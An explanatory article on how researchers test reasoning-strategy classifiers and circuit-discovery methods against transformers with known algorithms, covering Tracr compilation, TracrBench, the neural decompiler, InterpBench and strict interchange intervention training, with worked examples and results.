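# Testing reasoning-strategy classifiers on transformers with known algorithms

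## What a strategy classifier is and why it needs models with known algorithms

A strategy classifier is a procedure that examines a neural network and assigns the network, or one run of it, to one of several algorithms, or strategies, that could have produced its answers. Researchers build these classifiers mostly for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Some classifiers use a model's internal activity, and others use the reasoning it writes out. Classifiers are hard to check on models that learned from data, because nobody wrote down the algorithms those models use. Researchers therefore test them on models whose algorithm they already know, usually because they planted it there.

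Answers alone are not enough to identify an algorithm. For example, one algorithm could add 3, 5, 2 and 6 by keeping a running total of 8, then 10, then 16. Another could add neighbours in pairs, 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 6 = 8, and then add the two results to get 16. Both algorithms give the same answer for every list, so testing their answers can't distinguish them. They differ in their intermediate steps, and in this example only the running total produces 10. On eight numbers, the running total takes seven steps, each depending on the one before, while the pairwise method takes three rounds.

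Trained models can also use different algorithms for the same task. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of shuffles. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples learned different algorithms, and one of the two generally worked better on long sequences. So a model's strategy can matter in practice even when ordinary test scores don't show which one it uses.

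He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one item at a time) to track whether the count of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of internal units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This difference in size does not necessarily mean that the networks used different algorithms. The researchers also constructed two networks with identical input–output behaviour at a fixed delay, one with loops and one without, and proved that no number of trials on inputs and outputs at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

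### The parts of a transformer and the tools for examining them

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, a survey for newcomers, the vector for token *i* after layer *l* is

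h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where *a* is the output of the layer's attention heads and *f* is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer). Each layer adds to what is already there. Researchers call this accumulating sum the residual stream, and it works as a shared memory that later layers can use. The numbers inside the model on a particular input are its activations. Its weights are the fixed numbers that training leaves behind.

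The MLP processes each token position separately, and attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on, and these weights sum to 1. The table of these weights, with one row per position, is the head's attention pattern. In the addition example, a model that adds in pairs might have heads that attend one position back in the first layer, two back in the second and four back in the third. A model that keeps a running total would need a head that attends one position back in every layer. An algorithm's signature is the pattern of measurements it should produce.

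Usually only some of the heads and MLPs matter for a given task. The components and connections that carry out the computation form a circuit. To test a proposed circuit, researchers overwrite the activations of everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this work, lists this check as faithfulness.

A probe is a small model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from another model's activations. If a probe can recover the number 10 while the model adds 3, 5, 2 and 6, the model may be keeping a running total, or the probe may be computing 10 from the 3, 5 and 2 in the activations. Even a sound probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes this limit in its definition of probing.

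Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in its activations. An experimenter changes the first number from 3 to 4, so that the correct total becomes 17, and runs the model on the changed list. During this run, the experimenter replaces the activations at some chosen positions and layer with those from the original run. If the answer goes back to 16, the replacement activations carried the information the model needed about the first number. Li and colleagues score the effect on a scale where 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the original answer.

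Many language models also write intermediate text before they answer. This text is the trace, and it needs no special tools to read.

### Classifiers that read the inside and classifiers that read the trace

A classifier that works from attention patterns or activations assumes that each algorithm leaves a signature and that no other algorithm leaves the same one. The second assumption is weaker. Li and colleagues state that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a missing signature rules out the algorithm, but a model that shows the signature might be running a different algorithm.

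Conversely, models trained on the same task can have many different attention patterns. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) trained transformers on sequences of nested brackets, a task whose textbook solution keeps a stack of the brackets still open. Most of the resulting attention patterns looked nothing like a stack, and they varied even between models that differed only in their random starting weights. A classifier that looks for the textbook pattern would miss most of these models.

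A classifier trained on activations may detect something that is only correlated with the strategy. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to sort 750 questions by whether they called for deduction, induction or abduction (inference to the best explanation). The probe at layer 32 of 40 was right every time, but each type of question came from a different benchmark. When they subtracted from the activations whatever could be linearly predicted from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

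That subtraction is weaker evidence than it seems, because benchmark and reasoning type coincide perfectly in this data. Removing the benchmark's formatting would also have removed any real difference in reasoning. The safer conclusion is that labels of this kind cannot be used to tell whether a classifier detects reasoning or formatting. That test requires different strategies running on the same inputs, which planted algorithms can supply.

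A classifier that reads the trace assumes that the text records the process that produced the answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on the board game four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They converted 9,696 traces from 14 models into search trees, which are diagrams of the moves and replies each trace considers, and asked which rule best predicted the move the model then played. One rule passed values up from the deepest positions in the tree, as a chess program would. A myopic rule scored only the position right after each candidate move. The myopic rule predicted better for every model they fitted. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule alone was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule alone was right 512 times.

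They also deleted parts of the traces in three models and had the models choose again. Deleting the conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the move in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs on that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper lookahead reduced it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. So the moves depended on the traces, but hardly on the deep search in them. A classifier that labels a run as tree search because the trace contains "if I go here, they go there" would describe the text accurately but misidentify how the model chose its move. These results come from one game, and other tasks may well give different ones.

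Testing a classifier also requires a source of correct labels. For ordinary models, researchers tend to compare one reader of the traces with another, often using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two AI coders labelled the strategies in 924 written solutions to mathematics problems and reached a kappa of 0.805. Human agreement with them was 0.793, but this was measured on a sample of cases where the two AI coders had already agreed, which inflates the figure. In *Learning How to Cube* (2026), two human experts sorted the same 50 traces by main heuristic and reached a kappa of only 0.37. A language model's kappas with the two experts were 0.45 and 0.48.

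Even high agreement would not show that the labels match the model's computation, since the same text can mislead both readers. Probes have the same problem when their labels come from traces. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) trained a probe on early activations to predict whether the upcoming trace would derive its answer or enumerate cases. Even a perfect score would show only that the probe predicts the kind of text the model will write, and the model's computation could still differ from what that text describes.

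### Where a known algorithm comes from

Ground truth is the correct label that researchers compare a classifier's output with. It is mostly unavailable for natural models, which are trained in the ordinary way with nothing planted. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for real-world transformers.

More careful analysis may not fix this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network's units, and both matched it perfectly. If the usual criteria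 cannot narrow the explanations to one for a network this small, it is hard to see why they would for a language model.

The label therefore has to come from how the model was made, and some methods of making a model determine its algorithm much more fully than others.

The most certain way to get a model with a known algorithm is to write its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) compiles programs written in RASP, a small language for transformer operations, directly into transformer weights, so researchers know what every head and MLP computes and where each variable sits in the residual stream.

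Another approach is to train a model under constraints that enforce a circuit. InterpBench, the starting point for *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), is a set of transformers trained to follow the circuit of a compiled program while their weights became more natural. To the extent that the training succeeded, we know which component carries which variable, but gradient descent determined the details inside each component. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) used a looser constraint. It trained transformers towards the attention patterns of a written program, and its sorting model reached 99.0% accuracy. This constraint specifies where the heads attend but not how the model uses the information they gather.

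A weaker method is to restrict the architecture or the curriculum to favour one algorithm. A two-layer transformer has too few layers to do seven additions one after another, which is evidence against it keeping a running total when it adds eight numbers. But this doesn't show that the model adds in pairs, because a head could average the list by spreading its attention evenly, and an MLP could multiply the average by eight. Curricula don't guarantee a particular algorithm either. Li and colleagues could push models towards either of two algorithms by training them on a different task first, but they still had to measure which one each model had learned. The label then rests on the same sort of evidence that a classifier would use, so testing a classifier against it is partly circular.

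The last method is to train a model on the traces of an algorithm. A model trained on thousands of worked sums will write "3 + 5 = 8, 8 + 2 = 10, 10 + 6 = 16". Its makers know which procedure that text follows, but not whether the layers computed 16 from the written 10 or directly from the original list. Knowing only the task is even weaker evidence of the model's algorithm, because a task shows at most what information any correct method needs.

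### How to score a classifier

When the true strategies are known, researchers can tabulate them against the ones the classifier assigned in a confusion matrix. Psychologists run the same check on theories of human choice and call it model recovery. For example, *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* simulated 200 participants from each candidate theory, fitted every theory to each participant, and counted how often the correct theory was the best fit. If recovery is perfect, every cell on the matrix's diagonal is 1.

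Suppose 120 models add lists. Eighty keep a running total, twenty add in pairs, and twenty use the averaging trick, which is not among the classifier's candidates. The classifier may output "none of these".

| True strategy | Assigned: running total | Assigned: pairs | Assigned: none of these | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | 72 | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Pairs | 10 | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Averaging (unlisted) | 6 | 3 | 11 | 20 |

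The classifier correctly labels 72 running-total models, 8 pairwise models and 11 averaging models, so its accuracy is 91 out of 120, or 76%. Answering "running total" every time would score 67%. The rows are more informative, because they show that the classifier gets 8 of the 80 running-total models wrong (10%), 12 of the 20 pairwise models (60%) and 9 of the 20 averaging models (45%). The overall accuracy hides how poorly the classifier identifies pairwise models, because they are rare in the sample. If the sample had 20 running-total models and 80 pairwise ones, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 51%. The "pairs" column shows that only 8 of the 15 models given that label actually add in pairs.

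Some classifiers output a score instead of a label. Researchers often summarise their performance with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the strategy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In the example, the classifier wrongly put six models with a listed strategy in the "none of these" column. Without that column, though, all twenty averaging models would have received a wrong label, and nothing in the output would have revealed the error. This is a real risk because people draw up the list of candidates by hand, and a natural model may use a strategy that nobody has thought of. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test, and Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic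 Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call the process highly ad hoc. A testbed can measure how well a classifier rejects unlisted strategies if its makers plant some algorithms that they leave off the list.

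## Tracr: programs compiled into transformer weights

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) into transformer weights. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in 2021 so that each instruction matches something a transformer layer can do. Researchers were still building test models with Tracr in late 2026. The algorithm of a compiled model is certain, but it is less clear whether a classifier that works on compiled models would work on other transformers.

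### RASP's instructions

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each token position. Two are built in. `tokens` holds the input, and `indices` numbers the positions from 0. An elementwise map applies the same function at each position separately. For example, testing whether each token is "x" turns "x a c x" into 1, 0, 0, 1.

Two instructions move information between positions. `select` builds a table of ones and zeros, called a selector, with a row for each position and a column for each position that position could read from. The table has a 1 wherever a condition supplied by the programmer holds. `aggregate` then averages the values of another sequence at the selected positions in each row. A row that selects positions holding 10 and 20 gives 15, and a row that selects nothing gives 0.

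Tracr first computes every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed. It then translates the operations one at a time. An elementwise map becomes an MLP, which is a lookup table for categorical variables and a piecewise approximation of the function for numerical ones.

Tracr compiles a select–aggregate pair into an attention head. The selector determines the query–key weights, which control where the head attends. The `aggregate` operation determines the output–value weights, which control what the head reads at those positions and where it writes the result.

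Tracr also gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which are orthogonal to those of every other variable and stay the same in every layer. A numerical variable needs one direction, while a categorical variable needs one for each possible value. Finally, Tracr assigns the operations to layers with a heuristic that sometimes uses more layers than necessary.

### The program frac_prevs, step by step

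The paper's main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model has two attention layers and two MLPs, in alternation, and the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. Its residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On "x a c x", the first MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the `is_x` direction. The second attention layer then averages those values with this attention pattern:

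| Reading position | Start token | x | a | c | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Tracr requires every input to begin with an extra token, called the start token. A row of a selector can be empty, but a row of attention weights has to sum to 1, so a head with nothing to select attends to the start token.

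In this program the start token should get no weight, and its actual weight is effectively zero. Before the softmax, which turns scores into weights, a selected token has a score of 1, an unselected token 0 and the start token 1/2. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100, so the start token's weight is about e^−50 times that of a selected token. If no other token were selected, the start token would have the highest score, 50 against 0, and would get effectively all the weight. If the start token had always counted as selected, the outputs would have been 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5.

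RASP's `selector_width` instruction counts the ones in each row of a selector. Tracr implements it with a head that always attends to the start token as well as to the *w* selected tokens. The start token's weight is therefore 1/(1 + *w*), and an MLP recovers *w* from it. Applied to `prevs`, this head would give the last row of the table five weights of 1/5 instead of four weights of 1/4. So the same selector can produce different attention patterns depending on how the program uses it.

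### What the attention pattern leaves out

If the first line of the program tests for "a" instead of "x", the MLP writes 0, 1, 0, 0, and the outputs become 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The attention pattern does not change, because the selector depends only on position. Here the pattern shows where information comes from but not what the model computes with it.

Counting "x" and counting "a" are different tasks, so their answers would distinguish them. But two strategies for the same task can also share an attention pattern. Suppose a program marks the tokens that are *not* "x", averages those marks, and subtracts the result from 1. On "x a c x" the marks are 0, 1, 1, 0 and the averages are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, so the outputs are again 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The two programs have the same answers and the same attention pattern on every input, so a classifier that uses only attention patterns can do no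 better than guess between them.

A linear probe wouldn't distinguish the two programs either, since "is x" equals 1 minus "is not x". Intervening to set the head's output to zero would, because the original program then answers 0 everywhere, while the subtracting program answers 1.

In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) tried a more elaborate intervention on two compiled programs that both detect an "a" followed by a "b". One does so directly and the other in smaller steps, but their outputs agree at all 98 positions of the 30 possible inputs. At four intermediate steps, Lžičař disabled the pair of residual-stream directions that the compiler had used and recorded how the output changed. Lžičař then tested whether adjusting the strength of some other pair of directions could reproduce that change on inputs not used for fitting.

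The compiler's own pair of directions reproduced the response with essentially no error. Wrong pairs taken from elsewhere in the program had relative errors of at least 0.67, although the lowest error among 500 random pairs ranged from 0.009 to 0.058. At the programs' final outputs, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. In three of the four intermediate steps, the correct pair also lost its advantage when the two directions in each candidate pair could be mixed freely. Because the response to be explained came from the compiler's records, this method can check a proposed mechanism but can't yet find one.

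### Compressing the models

Reserving directions for each variable is wasteful, and trained transformers seem not to do it. They can store more variables than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to produce superposition in a model whose variables they knew. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training penalised errors in the final output and departures from the original model's output at each layer.

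Compressing the frac_prevs model from 14 dimensions to about 6 did not reduce its accuracy. In a version with 8 dimensions, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own directions. The directions for "a", "b" and "c", which the program never uses, disappeared, and the position numbers shared directions.

A sorting program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and uses that count as the token's target position. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original model's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original model stored the target position as a category, with one direction for each value, while the compressed model seemed to store it as a single number.

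This is still the same strategy at the level of "count the smaller tokens, then move", but a classifier that looks for the compiler's encoding would miss it. The researchers accepted that the compiler's annotations were no longer exact ground truth. The encoding changed even though they had trained only one matrix and explicitly penalised differences at every layer.

### TracrBench and the neural decompiler

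Testing a classifier takes many models, and RASP is awkward to write. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked language models to write RASP programs. They chose 121 simple algorithms and checked each generated program in five stages, including a comparison of the compiled transformer with a Python version on 1,000 inputs. An early GPT-4 model produced 49 correct programs, and the researchers wrote the rest by hand. On a test of 101 of these tasks, GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 correct programs, with 20 worked examples in its prompt and five attempts per task. It passed 96% when writing the same algorithms in Python.

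Those scores are from 2024 models, but the collection is still usable. Most of its programs contain between 3 and 10 RASP operations, and the longest has 43. Its drawback for testing strategy classifiers is that it contains only one program per task, so a classifier could name the algorithm just by recognising the task, much as Sahoo and colleagues' probe could succeed by recognising the benchmark.

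Another dataset from the same year does, by accident, contain different programs that behave alike. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs and compiled them all to train a network that translates weights back into code. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% of the programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, though only about 5% had identical code. Some of the matching programs will differ only trivially or even compile to the same weights, but others presumably compute the same outputs in different ways.

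Their decompiler is itself a transformer that reads each weight matrix of the compiled model as one token and writes RASP code. On 1,000 new programs, 26% of its outputs matched the original code exactly, and 73% behaved identically to it. When the decompiler instead saw the correct code so far at each step, exact matches rose to 30% but equivalent programs fell to 41%. The researchers attribute the fall to the decompiler no longer being able to build on its own earlier choices.

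The share of models whose strategy the decompiler recovered should lie between the 26% that match exactly and the 73% that behave identically. Exact matching is too strict because it counts "absolute value" as an error where the original has "replace negatives with zero", even when the input is a count and can't be negative. Testing only for identical behavior is too lenient because two different strategies can behave the same way.

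### Why compiled weights make a test too easy, or misleading

The standard objection to using compiled models is that they look nothing like trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero and that none of its variables are in superposition. They compared the weights of one MLP in a compiled frac_prevs model with those of a transformer trained on the same task, and the distributions were very different. Compression doesn't fix this, because components that were entirely zero stay in the model.

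Each of these differences makes classification easier. If every variable has its own direction, someone can follow the computation by reading one coordinate at a time. If the weights are mostly zeros, the ones that matter stand out. In a trained model, a classifier also has to ignore heads that compute something irrelevant, but a compiled model usually has only one or two heads per layer, and its idle parts, like the first attention layer in frac_prevs, contribute nothing.

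Another shortcut matters especially for strategy classifiers. Tracr builds each model to fit its program, so different strategies tend to produce different numbers of layers and dimensions. For instance, the subtracting version of frac_prevs needs its last MLP, which is idle in the original. A classifier could tell the two apart by checking whether that MLP is blank, without learning anything about counting. The neural decompiler's input includes the shape and position of every matrix, so some of its accuracy may come from cues like these. Padding all the models to the same size and randomly rotating their directions would remove the easiest cues.

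The attention patterns are also unusually clean. A RASP selector either selects a token or doesn't, and the factor of 100 before the softmax keeps the weights almost exactly equal across the selected tokens, whereas trained heads can spread their attention in any proportion.

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled models are still good for testing methods, though not for developing them, because a method that can interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret these simpler ones. Failure is therefore informative even if success isn't. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a "minimum bar", but add that some methods might depend on features that only real models have. This exception seems important because a tool designed to separate overlapping variables has nothing to separate in a Tracr model, so its failure there would be little evidence of how it performs elsewhere. Failure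 on a compiled model is stronger evidence against a classifier that claims to recognise a strategy from attention or activations in general.

### Compilers since Tracr

Later compilers handle more complicated programs, but most produce weights that are just as artificial. *ALTA* (2024) supports transformers that reuse the same layer weights, but acknowledges that it can reach only a relatively small part of the space of possible weights. *Loom* (2026) compiles a subset of C into instructions that a transformer executes. About 99.9% of that transformer's weights are zero, leaving roughly 8,000 nonzero. However, its design suggests a better experiment, in which two sorting programs would run on the same weights, so a classifier could not distinguish them by the model's size or its pattern of zeros.

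*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) adds compiled circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication to two pretrained language models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. On 1,200 six-digit problems, the modified models reached 99.17% and 100% accuracy. A classifier tested on them has to find the algorithm inside a much larger model. But the circuits sit in extra dimensions that Sah added to the residual stream, so the algorithm still has its own directions, separate from those the pretrained model uses. The circuits' non-zero weights make up less than 0.06% of the total. Versions that put the circuits in the existing dimensions either failed at arithmetic or damaged the model's other abilities.

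*LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends a similar compiler to embed one trained network in another. Researchers then know where the embedded network is, but not which algorithm it uses, because it learned that algorithm in training.

Language models can also write transformer weights without a compiler. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that set the weights of small transformers in code and was not allowed to train them. Running on Claude Opus 5.5, the agent reached 100% accuracy in all 26 runs on 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication. It also shrank the models as it worked, which made them less like naturally trained models. The smallest models with perfect accuracy had a median of 166 parameters.

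The same agent's language models are more interesting as test cases. Its best sentiment classifier matches 1,515 hand-written word patterns, looks back for a negating word, and adds up the evidence. This is a crude but known algorithm that operates on real sentences, which RASP testbeds mostly lack.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, studied a network that GPT-6 Astra had written to play the video game Breakout. It isn't a transformer, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero. Two AI models independently translated it back into Python programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states tested. Both also described the strategy as Astra had, which was to predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there. They did far better than the 2024 decompiler, but these weights are about as easy to read as weights can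 be. The researchers suggest using such networks to test interpretability methods, but note that their relevance to normally trained networks would still need to be established.

Training produces more natural weights than compiling does, but it makes the label less certain. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a 2019 language model, so that its residual stream would linearly encode the variables of a compiled program. Adding noise to that part of the residual stream hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model was using the program's variables.

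But it did not always use them as the program would. A model trained to count the x's in a string scored 99.2% on ordinary test strings but only 21.9% on strings made entirely of x's, which a model that really counts should handle easily. A bracket-matching model scored at least 96.6% on every unusual test. The label "runs this program" was therefore fairly safe for the bracket-matching model, but true of the counting model only on inputs like those in its training data. Strict interchange intervention training, the method behind InterpBench, adds a penalty whenever parts outside the planted circuit affect the answer.

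## InterpBench: trained transformers held to a known circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits, most of which come from Tracr programs. They wanted to know which component does what, as with Tracr, but in models whose weights resemble those of an ordinary trained model. Their method relies on interchange interventions, which researchers first used to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm and later to train a network to implement one.

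### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is the list 3, 5, 2, 6, the source is 1, 4, 7, 2, and we suspect that a model adds by keeping a running total.

1. Run the suspected algorithm on the source and note one variable. The total after three numbers is 12.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but set that variable to 12. The last number is 6, so the answer changes from 16 to 18.
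3. Run the model on the source and save the activations of the component that supposedly holds the total after three numbers.
4. Run the model on the base, put the saved activations into that component, and see whether the answer is also 18.

Steps 3 and 4 are activation patching. The interchange also makes the same swap in the algorithm, which gives a specific answer to compare with the model's. A model that adds in pairs would hold the sums 8 and 8 for the base and 5 and 9 for the source. Replacing the first base sum with the first source sum would give 13, and replacing the second with the second would give 17. The test can therefore distinguish between two strategies that always give the same answers without a swap. Researchers repeat it over many pairs of inputs, and the share on which the model and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

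### Training on the interventions

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned this test into a training method, interchange intervention training (IIT). They decide in advance which parts of the network should hold each variable of the algorithm. They then train the network on runs with swapped activations, using the algorithm's answer as the target:

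L_IIT = Σ Loss( IntInv(A, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here A is the algorithm, N is the network, b is the base and s is the source. V is a variable of the algorithm, Π(V) is the set of network components assigned to it, and IntInv is the output after the swap. The sum runs over pairs of inputs. If this loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means roughly that intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

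Gupta and colleagues noticed that IIT never intervenes on components that have no variable assigned to them. They illustrate the problem with the target 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. For example, node A could output 3x, node B could output x, and node C could output 2 − x, with the network adding the three. Only A has a variable assigned to it. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 4, the results are:

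| Run | A | B | C | Output | Output the circuit predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A from the source | 12 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| B from the source | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 |

IIT checks only the swap of A, which gives the right answer, so this network gets a perfect score. But B and C also compute with x, and the network is right only because their contributions cancel. Swapping B breaks that cancellation and reveals their contributions.

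Strict IIT adds that swap to the training. It picks a component U from outside the circuit, replaces its activations with those from the source, and penalises any departure from the base's correct answer, y_b:

L_strict = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

In the example, swapping B produces 8 where the correct answer is 5, so training pushes B to stop varying with x. But the penalty allows constant outputs. C could end up always outputting 2, because a swap would replace 2 with 2. These constants matter later, when researchers set components to zero.

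### The training setup and the 86 models

The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, more than most compiled models, so some heads can be left out of the circuit. Each head of the compiled model corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. A third loss trains the new model to answer correctly on ordinary runs. Training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card.

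Gupta and colleagues trained each of their 16 main models until it reached 100% on held-out data for both interchange intervention accuracy and strict interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Models trained with plain IIT also matched the algorithm when the researchers swapped components inside the circuit, but swaps outside it often changed the output. With strict IIT, the largest such effect on test data was 9%, in the model for Tracr's frac_prevs program, and most of the models showed no effect.

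Another 69 models came later, 59 of them based on TracrBench programs. Many of these fall short of 100% on one or both measures, usually by less than 0.1 percentage points. The tasks include removing repeated tokens, flagging spam keywords and squaring every number in a list. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, reviewed the early models and found that some did not work as intended and others were "pure memorization". They considered five tasks, including frac_prevs, the most robust.

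The remaining model handles indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Wang and colleagues had manually worked out a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, and InterpBench uses a simplified version. One head finds the name that appears twice and outputs the position where it first appeared. A second head passes this position to a third, which raises the scores of all names except the repeated one. Each of these steps corresponds to a whole layer of the trained model, so the ground truth is less precise than for the Tracr tasks.

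### How realistic the models are

Gupta and colleagues compared their models with natural ones trained on the same tasks. The weight distribution of the compiled frac_prevs model had a KL divergence of 6.87 from the natural model's, where 0 means identical distributions. The strict IIT model's divergence was only 0.16. This is fairly weak evidence of realism, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the algorithm without changing the distribution.

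The second comparison is more informative. The researchers used a circuit-discovery method to decide which components to discard, replaced those components' activations with their averages, and recorded the remaining accuracy at many cut-offs. Averaged over five tasks, the natural models' accuracy correlated at 0.80 with the strict IIT models' accuracy and at 0.57 with the compiled models' accuracy. The correlation was slightly higher for plain IIT models, at 0.86, so the strictness loss may reduce realism a little, although the researchers thought the difference too small to draw conclusions from.

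### Five circuit-discovery methods

A circuit-discovery method is meant to find the components and connections a model uses for a task. On natural models, researchers can compare its output only with circuits found by hand, and those circuits may be wrong. In GPT-2 small, for example, some components outside the published IOI circuit affect the answer more than some components inside it.

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods against the known circuits in InterpBench's 16 main models. They scored each method by its AUROC for ranking connections in the circuit above those outside it. The effect size below is the probability that ACDC scores higher on a randomly chosen model than the other method does on another randomly chosen model, with ties counting as half.

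| Method | How it works | p-value against ACDC | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) | Goes backwards from the output, cutting connections whose replacement barely changes it | – | – |
| Node subnetwork probing | Learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Does the same for connections | 0.028 | 0.541 |
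| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | Averages the gradients at several points between two inputs | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly beat node subnetwork probing, though the two had performed about equally in earlier tests on circuits found by hand. Part of its advantage probably comes from how the researchers scored node subnetwork probing. That method selects components, so they had to count a connection as selected whenever both of its ends were. The version of subnetwork probing that selects connections directly came much closer to ACDC, and the p-value of 0.028 is weak evidence of a difference between them, given that the researchers made several comparisons.

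InterpBench could not distinguish ACDC from EAP-IG. It concludes that the two are equally good, but a test on only 16 models could easily miss a moderate difference.

### Small gradients

The researchers also found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained them all the way to 100%. EAP estimates the effect of a connection as

(a − a′) · ∂m/∂z

where *a* and *a′* are the sending component's outputs on the two inputs, *m* is the score that measures the model's answer, and *z* is the input to the receiving component. If the gradient ∂m/∂z is close to zero, so is the estimate, even if replacing the connection would change the answer completely.

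Gradients at the original input can misrank connections when the output is flat around that input but changes sharply further away, as it can in a very confident model. Making every gradient equally small would not affect the ranking. EAP-IG averages gradients over points along a path from the original input, so it can pick up the sharp change, which may be why it did well.

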